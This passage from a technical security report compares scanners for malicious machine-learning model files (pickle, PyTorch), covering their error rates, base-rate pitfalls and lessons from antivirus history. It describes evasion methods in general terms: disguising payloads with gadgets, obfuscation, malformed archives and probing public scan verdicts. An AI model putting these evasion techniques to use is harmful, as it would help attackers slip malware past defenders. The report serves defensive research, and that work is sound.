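| GitHub | No scanner specific to models |
| Kaggle, which now includes TensorFlow Hub | None documented; relies partly on isolating the notebooks in which users run models |
| Keras Hub | None documented |
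| PyTorch Hub | None; loads code directly from GitHub repositories |

Kaggle's isolation protects people who run a model on Kaggle's own computers, but not those who download it. OpenCSG's result comes from a single set of uploads, so it doesn't show how often Gentel skips files.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) looked at the code that accompanies models on Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. It found that security enforcement varied between hubs. In more than 600 developer discussions, it found persistent confusion about what it means to let a repository run its own code.

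Less scanning has not obviously led to more malware. Ali and Case also tested 30,000 models from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle and found no malicious ones. At the rate of malicious models on Hugging Face, they would have found about 16. Attackers may prefer Hugging Face because it is the largest hub and has the most potential victims, and researchers may prefer it because it has the scanners they want to test. If so, Ali and Case found no malicious models on the other hubs because attackers and researchers had little interest in those hubs, and that could change quickly.

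### The case for scanning at the hub

Scanning on a hub can protect people who know nothing about pickle. When a scanner's developers close a gap, users of the command-line tool have to install the new version, but a hub can update its own copy once for everyone. Protect AI's bug bounty programme had produced more than 200 reports by April 2025, and the company applied the resulting detections to all its Hugging Face scans. It reports that Guardian was warning about models that exploited the first `safe_mode` flaw in Keras before the flaw became public. Cisco's new detections for ClamAV spread even further, because anyone who uses the free program received them.

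Scanning each commit also helps against an attack that users could hardly notice. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who hijacks an account and replaces the files of a popular, trusted model. The model's download count and reputation stay the same, but the scanners check the new files like any other upload.

Hubs can also remove a file for everyone at once. Hugging Face took down the nullifAI models within 24 hours of a report, and the Qwen2 imitation with the reverse shell within two days. In both cases, someone outside Hugging Face had to find the models first. Removal doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

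An improved scanner protects users from old uploads only if the hub scans those files again. In March 2025, Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page listed commits and repository visits as triggers for a scan. The current version lists only commits. Some partners scan more than new uploads, since Guardian covered 1.41 million repositories within six months and VirusTotal scans continuously.

One result suggests that Hugging Face may keep showing users an old ClamAV verdict after the scanner has improved. Pradhan and colleagues' 2026 comparison includes a model that runs a shell command through an undisguised import, `posix system`, but Hugging Face showed no ClamAV detection for it. JFrog had written about this model in early 2025, months before Cisco added detection of dangerous pickles to ClamAV, so the verdict may date from a scan with the older version.

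## How often scanners are wrong

Published error rates for the same scanner vary widely. In studies from 2025 and 2026, Fickling caught between 2% and 100% of the malicious files, and ModelScan flagged between 0% and 100% of the harmless ones. The researchers used different versions of the tools, but much of the variation comes from how they chose the test files and counted the results.

### The measures

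A scanner is wrong when it passes a malicious file (a false negative, or FN) or flags a harmless one (a false positive, or FP). It is right when it flags a malicious file (a true positive, or TP) or passes a harmless one (a true negative, or TN).

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flagged files that are malicious |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of malicious files that the scanner flags |
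| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | A single score that is high only if both are high |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless files that the scanner flags |
| False-negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of malicious files that the scanner passes |
| Scanning coverage | Files with a verdict / all files | How often the scanner reaches any verdict |

Precision and F1 scores are not comparable between test sets with different shares of malicious files. Suppose a scanner catches eight of 10 malicious files and wrongly flags nine of 90 harmless ones. Its recall is 80%, its false-positive rate is 10%, its precision is 47% and its F1 is 0.59. If the test set had the same 10 malicious files but 990 harmless ones, the scanner would wrongly flag about 99. Its recall and false-positive rate would stay the same, but its precision would fall to 7% and its F1 to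 0.14.

Researchers do not always compute F1 the same way either. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.90 for a classifier trained on how often each opcode occurs in a file, and at most 0.63 for existing scanners. The reported detection rates imply that the classifier caught 14 of 16 malicious test files and wrongly flagged four of 130 harmless ones, which gives an ordinary F1 of 0.82. The 0.90 matches the average of that score and the F1 for recognising harmless files, which is high because most of the files are harmless. Because the existing scanners' scores use the ordinary formula, the classifier's advantage on these files is smaller than the paper suggests.

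### Files without a verdict

For *Beyond F1*, published in August 2026, researchers at eBay built 170 synthetic pickle and PyTorch files. They grouped renamed copies of the same file, which left 145 families. Of these, 70 were malicious, 65 were harmless, and 10 were deliberately damaged and had no label.

| Scanner | Malicious: flagged | Malicious: no verdict | Harmless: passed | Harmless: flagged | Harmless: no verdict |
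|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan 0.8.6 | 22 | 48 | 45 | 0 | 20 |
| Fickling 0.1.12 | 60 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 15 |
| ModelAudit 0.2.52 | 70 | 0 | 5 | 60 | 0 |

ModelScan gave a verdict for only 67 of the 135 labelled families, but every verdict was correct, so its F1 on those families was 1.0. If the 48 malicious families without a verdict count as misses, its recall is 31% and its F1 is 0.48. Few of the unfinished scans can have timed out, because 95% of ModelScan's runs took at most 16.3 seconds and the limit was 60 seconds.

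The relevant score depends on what the user does when a scan fails. If the user loads the file anyway, the 31% score applies. With ModelScan, a user who refuses every file without a clean verdict would have blocked all 70 malicious families and 20 of the 65 harmless ones. The same rule would have blocked all 70 malicious families and 60 harmless ones with ModelAudit, and every family with Fickling.

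All the false alarms came from harmless files that used custom instructions to rebuild their objects. ModelAudit and Fickling warn about such instructions because they could run harmful code, while *Beyond F1* labels a file by what its code does. A company that wants no code in its model files might consider those warnings correct. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary downloads, because the researchers chose the mix of files to show differences between scanners.

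### The PickleBall files

Several studies reuse the 336 files that Kellas and colleagues collected to test PickleBall. To find harmless models, the team reviewed the 400 most popular pickle models whose documentation named a library for loading them. They chose 16 libraries and collected 252 models with at least 100 downloads a month. Nearly all of the 84 malicious files came from two earlier scanning projects, which had found them on Hugging Face.

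This origin favours scanners, because the collection excludes any attack that the earlier projects could not detect. The same problem affects other test sets. Pradhan and colleagues note that MalHug's 91 malicious models are ones that MalHug itself found.

Ali and Case used the collection to compare their dynamic scanner, ModelShield, with six other tools.

| Tool | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) | Precision | F1 |
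|---|---|---|---|---|
| picklescan 1.0.4 | 79 | 16 | 83.2% | 0.883 |
| ModelScan 0.8.8 | 75 | 16 | 82.4% | 0.857 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | 62.2% | 0.767 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 100% | 0.718 |
| ModelAudit 0.2.45 | 82 | 91 | 47.4% | 0.638 |
| DynaHug | 84 | 252 | 25.0% | 0.400 |
| Fickling 0.1.11 | 2 | 252 | 0.8% | 0.012 |

ModelScan's counts are well supported, since Kellas and colleagues had obtained the same ones in 2025. All 16 of its false alarms came from `getattr`. Kellas and colleagues traced five of its nine misses to functions missing from the blocklist and three to files that load a second payload while running. The ninth is debatable as a miss. That file hid its payload after an early STOP opcode, where ModelScan stopped reading, but Python stops there too, so the payload would not run unless another malicious file loaded the rest.

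DynaHug, another dynamic scanner, learned what normal behaviour looks like from text-generation models and treated every other kind of model as abnormal.

ModelAudit's 91 false alarms included ordinary collections of weights flagged as an attack on PyTorch's restricted mode, warnings about flaws in particular software versions, and parameter names misread as dangerous functions. Chhabria had announced the tool as having "zero false positives" on thousands of real models. The more detailed account describes several rounds of removing false alarms on Hugging Face models, then a final run on 100 models that produced none, and later scans of more than 200 other models that also produced none. Developers who have spent months correcting errors on one group of models can expect fewer errors there than on models someone else picked.

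Promptfoo publishes ModelAudit, as *Beyond F1* states. Ali and Case credit the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, but Chhabria worked on the tool at Promptfoo and announced its open-source release. OpenAI has since announced that it is acquiring Promptfoo.

### ModelShield and its 37 misses

ModelShield loads and runs each model on an isolated Linux machine and watches its system calls, such as requests to open a file, start another program or use the network.

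1. It identifies the file's format, picks one of five prepared Python installations, and creates an artificial input, such as a random image.
2. It wraps the framework's loading function so that everything the function does carries an identifying tag.
3. Small programs inside the Linux kernel record the system calls and their tags. Any new thread or process inherits the tag, so ModelShield can tell the model's actions from other activity on the machine.
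4. It runs the loaded model on the artificial input and records those calls too.
5. It compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of attack.

Ordinary software opens many files and network connections, so most patterns require several linked steps. A typical pattern for data theft matches only if the process reads a credentials file and then sends data to an outside address. ModelShield can also check that the amount sent is plausible for the amount read. These requirements help explain why ModelShield raised no false alarms.

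It caught only 47 of the 84 malicious files, and Ali and Case give a cause for each miss.

| Files | Why ModelShield reported nothing |
|---|---|
| 16 | The payload only prints text |
| 5 | The payload needs a package that was not installed |
| 4 | The payload writes a file to a place that is not sensitive |
| 4 | The payload works only on Windows |
| 4 | The payload contains an error or needs a missing file |
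| 3 | The file compiles code without running it, opens a debugger, or rebuilds an array |
| 1 | The file has no payload and its label is wrong |

After Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught those five files as well. The definition of "malicious" affects the detection rate even more. Excluding files that did nothing harmful, had defects or carried the wrong label, 56 could do damage on a suitable machine. ModelShield caught 47 of them (84%) at first and 52 (93%) with the extra packages. The four it still missed were the Windows files.

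A scanner that passes a file that prints a greeting has made a mistake only if the user wants to refuse all unexpected code. Static scanners are better for that purpose, and Ali and Case recommend using both kinds of scanner.

ModelTracer performed similarly on the same files, with no false alarms and 40 misses. Kellas and colleagues blamed the misses on its short list of suspicious system calls, but Ali and Case's results suggest that many of the 40 files did nothing harmful for it to observe.

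### The limits of dynamic scanning

A dynamic scanner can report only what happens during the test. A payload may wait for a certain date or input. It may also need an operating system or library that the test machine lacks, as the PickleBall files showed. A malformed file can crash the framework before the payload runs.

ModelShield's false-positive rate is also uncertain. It raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would raise more than 1,200 false alarms on 105,000 files.

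Speed is less of an obstacle. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 seconds for ModelScan, and one copy can process about 4,900 models a day. Hugging Face was gaining a new model every seven seconds in August 2025, so three copies could have kept up. This estimate excludes download time, and ModelShield skips files larger than 5 GB.

### Scores on DITTO's benchmark

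Qin and colleagues also tested three static scanners on PickleBench, the benchmark they built for DITTO. Most of its malicious files and about a quarter of its harmless ones come from the PickleBall collection.

| Scanner | Coverage | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 |
| picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 |

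The error rates exclude files that a scanner failed to scan. ModelScan passed seven malicious files as clean, and its published scores imply that it failed to scan another nine. It therefore gave no warning about 16 of the 92 malicious files, or 17%, which is about twice its reported false-negative rate.

The choice of harmless files, by contrast, makes ModelScan look worse. Its 4.9% false-positive rate comes from 37 false alarms on 750 harmless files. Qin and colleagues included 21 of those files because Hugging Face had labelled them "unsafe", and ModelScan flagged all 21. Without them, its false-positive rate would be about 2.2%. Pradhan and colleagues saw no false alarms from ModelScan on 3,000 text-generation models, which rarely use functions such as `getattr`.

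Picklescan's false-alarm rate was 28.7% in Qin and colleagues' test but 6.3% in Ali and Case's, even though the two tests share many files. Subtracting the other sources from Qin and colleagues' total leaves about 95 false alarms on the harmless PickleBall files, where Ali and Case counted 16. The difference probably comes from picklescan's middle category, "suspicious". Qin and colleagues credited picklescan with detecting their extension-registry attacks when it flagged an import it did not recognise, so they seem to have counted suspicious imports as alarms. Ali and Case apparently counted only dangerous ones. PyTorch's `weights_only` mode rejects 95 of the harmless PickleBall models for using functions outside its list, which fits this explanation.

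The same choice also affects how many malicious files a scanner is counted as missing. Picklescan missed none of the malicious files it could scan in Qin and colleagues' test, but it missed five of 84 in Ali and Case's. A company that relies on the exit code should expect results closer to Ali and Case's.

### Why Fickling's results disagree

Fickling's scores vary more than any other tool's.

| Study | Malicious files caught | Harmless files flagged |
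|---|---|---|
| Ali and Case, PickleBall files | 2 of 84 | 252 of 252 |
| Ohayon and colleagues, PickleBall files | 88% | 43% |
| Qin and colleagues, PickleBench | 99% of those scanned | 99.5% of those scanned |
| *Beyond F1*, synthetic files | 60 of 60 scanned | 50 of 50 scanned |
| Pradhan and colleagues, ShadowPickle attacks | 3,000 of 3,000 | 2,834 of 3,000 |
| Trail of Bits, files with added payloads | 100% | 1% |

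Ali and Case explain that Fickling could not read PyTorch's archives and crashed on some opcodes. This may be because they ran Fickling without the optional PyTorch extra, which its PyTorch module requires, according to PyPI. Qin and colleagues got a verdict on nearly all of a very similar set of malicious files.

Unreadable archives cannot fully explain Fickling's results, because a scanner that failed on them should not have flagged all 252 harmless models, most of which are PyTorch files too. Ali and Case may have counted a failed scan as an alarm when the file was harmless and as a miss when it was malicious. If all of Fickling's verdicts were reversed, it would be the best tool in their table, with 82 malicious files caught and no false alarms. A scanner is unlikely to be that consistently wrong, so the figure of two malicious files caught out of 84 probably reflects the test setup more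 than Fickling's rules.

The high detection rates in the other studies mostly come with very high false-positive rates, because Fickling's default list permits so little. The exception is Trail of Bits' own test, which used the company's longer list for machine learning. The company took clean files from public Hugging Face repositories and added payloads to them to make the malicious ones. It had built the list from popular files on the same hub, so the clean test files resembled those used to build the list. The result shows that an allowlist can work well on popular models, but it is weaker evidence for how well one works on unusual models.

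Results can also be wrong because researchers misread a scanner's output. Ohayon and colleagues report that ModelScan flagged every harmless file in two collections, including PickleBall's. Kellas and colleagues and Ali and Case both found that ModelScan flagged 16 of PickleBall's 252 harmless files. A blocklist scanner should not flag a file containing only ordinary imports, so Ohayon and colleagues probably misread its reports. Their 8% detection rate for VirusTotal has a different weakness. They only looked up each file's digital fingerprint, so VirusTotal could not recognise a file that nobody had submitted before.

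### Malicious models found on Hugging Face

Ali and Case also ran the static scanners on the 41 malicious models that ModelShield had found among 105,000 recent Hugging Face uploads.

| Format | Malicious models | ModelScan | picklescan | Fickling | ModelAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | 19 | 3 | 9 | 19 | 16 |
| PyTorch | 9 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Joblib | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| NumPy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
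| dill | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| scikit-learn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 12 (29%) | 23 (56%) | 33 (80%) | 38 (93%) |

ModelAudit's three misses were files on which it hung. Hugging Face's own scanners had fully flagged six of the models and partly flagged one.

These rates are much lower than ModelScan's 89% and picklescan's 94% on the PickleBall files, probably mainly because people made many of the 41 specifically to get past a scanner. The names of 31 include "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), and one account had uploaded nine of them. Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real malware, and 35 had no downloads when they found them. The percentages therefore measure how well the tools handle deliberate evasion and are a poor guide to how well they detect typical attacks.

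ModelShield's score of 41 out of 41 doesn't show how many malicious models it missed, because it selected the models it was scored on. To estimate that number, Ali and Case ran all four static scanners on a sample of 10,000 models and inspected every file that any of them flagged. They confirmed eight as malicious, of which ModelShield had detected five. Two of the three it missed crashed the framework before their payloads ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. If ModelShield missed the same share in the full scan, the 105,000 uploads contained about 66 malicious models instead of 41.

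### When nearly every file is harmless

A false-positive rate of 5% produces mostly false alarms on a hub where about one file in 2,600 is malicious, even though it looks tolerable in a test set where a quarter of the files are malicious. The calculation below applies ModelScan's error rates from DITTO's benchmark to the 105,000 uploads.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 41 × (1 − 0.084) | about 38 |
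| Harmless files flagged | 104,959 × 0.049 | about 5,140 |
| Precision | 38 / (38 + 5,140) | about 0.7% |

Someone reviewing these alerts would check about 137 files for each malicious one. For half the alerts to be real, ModelScan's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.04%. Even DITTO's false-positive rate of 0.7% would produce more than 700 false alarms.

The example simplifies by assuming that ModelScan reaches a verdict on every file, that ModelShield found every malicious model, and that ordinary uploads resemble the harmless files in the benchmark. Leaving out the 21 files that Hugging Face had already labelled "unsafe" would cut the false alarms to about 2,300. But ModelScan caught only 12 of the 41 malicious models when Ali and Case tried it, far fewer than 38. None of these changes would raise precision above 2%.

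In the sample of 10,000 models, the four static scanners together flagged 565 files, of which eight were malicious, so their combined precision was 1.4%. The other 557 were false alarms, close to the figure of about 490 that the worked example would predict for a sample of that size. The match is partly luck, because the prediction is for ModelScan alone and the count is for four tools. The sample also casts further doubt on Fickling's result on the PickleBall files. If Fickling really flagged every harmless pickle, the total should have been far higher than 565, unless the sample contained very few pickles.

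The low base rate also limits how much a user can learn from a clean verdict. Before any scan, one of these uploads has about a one in 2,600 chance of being malicious. At the error rates from the benchmark, a clean verdict from ModelScan would lower that chance to about one in 29,000. Based on the 29 malicious models that ModelScan actually missed, the chance falls only to about one in 3,400.

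## What antivirus evasion showed earlier

Antivirus developers faced many of the same problems decades before anyone scanned a model file. Their scanners also had to classify a file as safe or malicious before the user ran it, and virus writers could test new viruses against the same products their victims used.

### From signatures to reputation

The first file viruses attached exact copies of themselves to other programs. Nachenberg (1997) explains in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* that researchers could therefore choose a signature for each virus, a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of it and nowhere else. Scanners searched each program for every known signature. Developers later sped this up by checking only the places where viruses usually attached themselves, such as the start and end of the file.

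Virus writers then began encrypting their viruses. An encrypted virus had a scrambled body and a routine that unscrambled it when the program ran. The key changed with each infection, so the body looked different every time. But the unscrambling routine stayed the same, so scanners could search for that instead. Because these routines were short, a harmless program was more likely to contain the same bytes.

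Polymorphic viruses had no such fixed part, because each carried a mutation engine that wrote a new unscrambling routine for every infection. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) dates the first widespread infections to 1991. A year later, a virus writer known as Dark Avenger gave others a ready-made engine with instructions. Ször and Ferrie, in *Hunting For Metamorphic*, recall that most scanners missed some files infected by viruses using this engine, occasionally as many as 10%. Even a small miss rate was serious, because if a user replaced only the infected files that the scanner found, the missed ones could reinfect the machine until every file carried a copy the scanner couldn't detect.

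Antivirus developers responded with emulation. The scanner ran the program inside a simulated computer, waited for any virus to unscramble itself, and searched the simulated memory for ordinary signatures. This worked no matter how much the unscrambling routines varied, because each copy had to restore the same body before it could do anything. It was hard to decide when to stop, because a clean program would never reveal a virus however long it ran, and users would not wait several minutes for each file.

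Heuristics, or rules of thumb, helped with that decision. In an example from Symantec, the scanner starts by giving each program a 10% probability of infection and continues emulating it while the probability stays above zero. If the program overwrites a value before using it, the scanner raises the probability by 1.2%, because polymorphic viruses often did pointless calculations as a disguise. Fickling's check for unused variables relies on the same idea. Symantec warned that heuristics needed constant retuning, and that changing rules written for 500 viruses to catch five new ones might make them miss ten of the original 500. The company was promoting a replacement for generic heuristics at the time.

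Packers compress or encrypt a program and restore it in memory when it runs. They began as a way to make files smaller, but by 2015 most malware used them, according to *SoK* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues, 2015). Nearly all antivirus products could unpack files to some extent, but about 35% of packed malware used packers written by its own developers. Dark Reading's *Unpacking Packed Malware* reports that many products treated packing alone as a sign of malware, a rule that also affects harmless packed software. ModelAudit makes a similar tradeoff when it warns about any custom instructions for rebuilding an object.

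Behavioural detection watches what a program does on the user's computer, such as which files it changes. Disguising the file doesn't help an attacker much here, but the program is already running when the detector notices it. Ször and Ferrie note that behaviour blocking never became as popular as scanning.

Attackers also began generating a slightly different file for every download, as F-Secure's *What's the Deal with Prevalence* describes. A signature for one file was useless against the next, but the files' rarity became a warning sign. Symantec released its first product based on file reputation in September 2009, according to Nachenberg and Seshadri's *An analysis of real-world effectiveness of reputation-based security*. According to a Symantec presentation (2009), a file's reputation score depended on how common the file was, how long it had existed, where it came from and who used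 it, but not on its contents. More than 35 million users supplied the data.

Reputation works less well for files that appear on only one machine, because so many of them are harmless. *Large Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* describes a static classifier that caught 92% of the remaining malicious ones, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. A model hub could judge reputation by download counts and account ages, but it would face the same problem because many harmless models have hardly any downloads.

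### Known viruses in disguise

Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, measured how well scanners recognised altered copies of viruses they already knew. They chose eight Visual Basic viruses that three commercial scanners detected in their original form. Their tool then rewrote each virus without changing what it did, by renaming variables, inserting useless code, rearranging the lines, or encoding the program as text that the program decoded when it ran. This produced between 31 and 5,592 variants of each virus.

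The table gives the share of variants that each scanner missed for four of the viruses, averaged over the four kinds of disguise. An asterisk means the scanner's signature covered the whole virus.

| Virus | Norton | Sophos | McAfee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 12% | 12% | 75%* |
| Melissa | 87%* | 100%* | 5% |
| Lucky2 | 85% | 100%* | 53% |
| Yovp | 56% | 100%* | 38% |

The scanners were much better at detecting viruses with renamed variables or useless code than viruses that had been rearranged or encoded. The same scanner could miss 5% of one virus's variants and 75% of another's, so detection depended heavily on which parts of a virus the scanner's developers had used as the signature. Eight viruses are too few to rank the products, and the researchers warn against doing so.

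The researchers also worked out the signatures without seeing the scanners' code. They encoded part of a virus, checked whether the scanner still detected it, and repeatedly halved the search range to find the lines that triggered detection. One Norton signature was a single line that copied the virus to another file. When they saved a draft of the paper containing the recovered signatures, one author's antivirus program quarantined the file.

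The equivalent disguise in a pickle is a gadget. The lists that picklescan and ModelScan use are public, so nobody has to work out their rules by experiment. Protect AI's commercial scanner is closed, but Hugging Face publishes the scanner's verdict on every upload, so an attacker could learn about its rules much as Christodorescu and Jha did with antivirus scanners.

### Hiding what a program does

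Some researchers tried to make scanners harder to fool with disguised code by analysing what the code did instead of matching its bytes. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda tested whether attackers could defeat this approach too. They replaced fixed numbers in a program, such as the addresses of the functions it calls, with calculations that always gave the right number but whose results were hard to predict without running the program.

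In the strongest version, the program tested random values against a logical formula that no values could satisfy, so the result was always the same. To know this in advance, a scanner would have to prove that the formula had no solution. That problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

Researchers disguised three worms, two MyDoom variants and one Klez variant, and tested them on four commercial scanners that had detected the originals. Two scanners missed all three disguised worms, and the other two missed one each. The remaining detections relied on stored data that an attacker could also change. A research tool that looked for programs copying their own files had recognised all three originals but missed every disguised version.

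The disguise was also practical. With the simpler calculations, it made Linux programs more than three times as large on average, but only 11 of the 774 rewritten programs crashed. Fred Cohen had already proved that perfect virus detection is impossible, and this experiment showed that an automatic tool could defeat advanced static analysis of real malware. Moser and colleagues concluded that scanners also needed dynamic analysis, because most such disguises stop working once the code runs.

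Pickle opcodes can't hide values this way because they have no tests, loops or arithmetic. An attacker could put disguised Python code in a string and pass it to `eval`, but a scanner would still find the import of `eval`.

### Files that scanners misread

*Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit* (Jana and Shmatikov, 2012) showed that a virus can evade antivirus scanners without any change to its code. Jana and Shmatikov took five simple viruses, altered only the information that describes each file, and submitted the altered files to VirusTotal. An attack succeeded if a scanner recognised the original file but not the altered one, and the intended application could still open the altered file. They found 45 attacks, and each of the 36 scanners they tested was vulnerable to some of them.

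Chameleon attacks made the scanner mistake one type of file for another, and werewolf attacks made it misread the file's structure. Securelist's *Magic byte vulnerability* describes an earlier case of the first kind, in which a false header made most scanners treat a malicious script as an ordinary program.

One werewolf attack used a TAR archive that gave the wrong length for its first file, and 35 of the 36 scanners failed to find the virus in the second file. The unpacking program used the archive's checksum to detect the error, then searched for the next valid entry and extracted the virus. Most scanners were too tolerant because they ignored the checksums. Ignoring them seems cautious, since a damaged archive can still contain a virus. Picklescan was later too strict, because it required correct checksums while PyTorch ignored them.

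The researchers found many of the attacks with an automated tool, which changed one field at a time in a harmless file and checked whether the application still accepted the file. If it did, the tool made the same change to an infected file and submitted that to the scanners. The tool found errors in 21 scanners. PickleFuzzer later used a similar method on Python's pickle parsers.

Jana and Shmatikov doubted that better parsers would solve the problem. An antivirus scanner would have to reproduce the behaviour of every application that might open a file, including its bugs, and keep up with every new version. Rejecting malformed files was also impractical, because up to 68% of Windows programs in circulation did not conform to their format's specification. Both problems are smaller for model scanners, which have far fewer loaders to imitate and, in picklescan's case, few unreadable files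 to reject.

The researchers suggested an approach similar to DITTO's, in which applications parse a file, then pass it to the scanner before using the result. They also warned that a malicious file could attack the parser, and advised running the parser with as few privileges as possible.

Scanners that check files whenever a program opens them caught viruses hidden in malformed archives, because the user had to unpack the virus before running it. These scanners give less protection against malicious PyTorch models, because `torch.load` reads the pickle directly from the archive and never saves it as a separate file.

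### Testing an attack before release

Jana and Shmatikov used VirusTotal to find out which scanners each altered file could evade, and an attacker could do the same. Hugging Face publishes its scan results, which unintentionally lets people test model files in a similar way. Some people probably already do this, judging by the names of many of the malicious models that Ali and Case found on the site.

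An attacker who tests a file on a public hub risks having defenders find and study it. Testing with picklescan or ModelScan on a private computer avoids this risk, but the attacker learns nothing about the commercial scanners.

### What antivirus scanning achieved

Signatures were an efficient way to find and remove viruses that researchers had already seen. Once a company had analysed a virus, all its customers could detect exact copies. Christodorescu and Jha note that certification laboratories required scanners to detect every virus on a current list of those in circulation, and at least 90% of known viruses that were not spreading. These tests set a high standard for known viruses but did not measure how well scanners handled new or disguised ones.

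Most early viruses also made little effort to hide. In 1996, about 5% of the more than 8,000 viruses known to Symantec were polymorphic, and only 20 of those were in circulation. Emulation later made even polymorphic viruses fairly easy to handle for most of the antivirus products that survived. Ször and Ferrie write that a new polymorphic virus could take weeks or months to create, while a researcher might need only minutes or a few days to detect it. Scanning made virus writers' work slower and more difficult, though it did not stop them.

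Model scanners provide some of the same benefits. Picklescan, for example, caught most of the malicious files in the PickleBall collection. But recognising exact copies is less useful for models than it was for viruses, because a malicious model doesn't copy itself to other files, and deleting it from the hub prevents further downloads.

### Where the comparison fails

Moser and colleagues demonstrated that a Windows program can hide which system functions it calls, but a pickle has to name everything it imports, even a helper gadget. A scanner can also emulate a pickle to the end, because each opcode runs at most once.

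Virus writers could rewrite their own code in endless ways, but a gadget must already exist in a library on the victim's computer. PickleCloak's search showed that attackers still have many gadgets to choose from.

Allowlists are much more practical for model files than for ordinary software. Most models need few callables, and PyTorch's fixed allowlist was enough for most of the popular repositories in the PickleBall study. No comparable list could cover ordinary software, because people expect to run new programs that do new things.

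The largest difference is that developers can often stop using pickle, because a trained model consists mostly of numbers. An operating system, by contrast, has to run programs to be useful. A pickle file is more like a document with macros than a program, since most documents work well without macros.

XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees, can save a complete model as JSON with no executable code. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* attributes this to the fixed structure of such models, which don't need custom code to define them. Neural networks vary much more in structure, so a data-only file usually holds just their weights. Even XGBoost's JSON files omit some training settings, such as the maximum depth of the trees, and its developers recommend pickle for people who need to save those too.

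## Whether a scanner can catch every malicious file

Antivirus researchers have known since the 1980s that no program can correctly sort every other program into infected and clean. But pickle files are much simpler than ordinary programs, and a scanner could be safe to rely on without being perfect.

A scanner is sound if it never passes a malicious file, even if it also flags harmless ones. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector that calls everything a virus has no false negatives. But a scanner that flags nearly everything can still be unsound. On DITTO's benchmark, Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless files it scanned and missed a malicious one. The useful question is whether a static scanner can be sound and still pass most harmless files.

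The answer depends partly on what "malicious" means, which Evans considers highly subjective. A program that replaces the advertisements in web pages might be malware, or an ad blocker that the user chose. For model files, the easiest definition to work with is a strict one that counts a file as malicious if it does anything besides rebuild a model. The definition also has to cover what happens after loading, because the threat model of Kellas and colleagues includes a pickle that replaces one of the model's methods with a harmful function, which runs only when someone uses the model.

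### Why no virus detector can be perfect

Cohen (1984) gave a short proof by contradiction in *Cure of Computer Viruses*. A virus here is a program that copies itself, possibly in altered form, into other programs.

1. Suppose that a perfect detector exists. It always finishes, and it correctly answers whether any given program is a virus.
2. Someone writes a program that begins by running the detector on itself.
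3. If the detector answers "virus", the program infects nothing. It is therefore not a virus, and the detector is wrong.
4. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects other files. It is therefore a virus, and the detector is wrong again.
5. The detector gives a wrong answer either way, so no perfect detector can exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, is much broader. It covers any question about what a program does, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program and always finish. The proof builds on Alan Turing's discovery in the 1930s that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Evans works through the case of viruses:

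1. Take any program, P, and redirect everything it writes to a temporary copy of the user's files, so that P itself can't infect anything.
2. Add an instruction after P that infects a real file.
3. The combined program reaches that instruction only if P stops. It is a virus if P stops and harmless if P runs forever.
4. A perfect virus detector would therefore reveal whether P stops, which Turing had proved impossible in general.

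The same steps work if the added instruction sends a password over the network, or does almost anything else.

Both results concern what a program does, so they don't prevent a scanner from checking what its text contains. A simple search can always establish whether a file contains the word `eval`. The results also rule out only a detector that never misses a malicious program and never flags a harmless one. A detector can still be right about nearly every program that people write in practice, or make mistakes only by flagging harmless programs.

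### What pickle's lack of loops changes

The pickle machine executes each opcode once, in order, and cannot jump back. Evans notes that programs without backward jumps always finish, so Turing's halting problem does not arise for the opcodes themselves. No one could write Cohen's self-contradicting program in opcodes alone either, because it has to act differently depending on the detector's answer, and pickle has no instruction for testing a value.

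The difficulty comes from the functions that a pickle calls. If a file passes a string of Python code to `eval`, the string can contain any program, including one with loops and conditionals. Cohen's argument then applies in full, because the code could run the scanner on its own file and do harm only if the scanner marked the file as safe.

Blocking `eval` and similar functions does not fully solve the problem. *Sour Pickles* (Slaviero, 2011) mentions a known trick for running implicit loops in pickle. *Pickle.loads is Turing complete* (Gilbert189), an entry on a wiki about unusual programming languages, outlines how ordinary iterator functions from Python's standard library can supply the loops that pickle lacks. A pickle that is allowed to call such functions can in principle carry out any computation, even though none of the functions looks dangerous.

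If none of the permitted functions can reach files, the network or other parts of the running program, a file's computations can at worst waste time and memory. But computation makes static scanning harder, because a value the scanner needs, such as the name of an import, may be the result of a call instead of a string written in the file. To find that value, the scanner would have to run the call or correctly predict its result.

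### A narrower question that a scanner can answer

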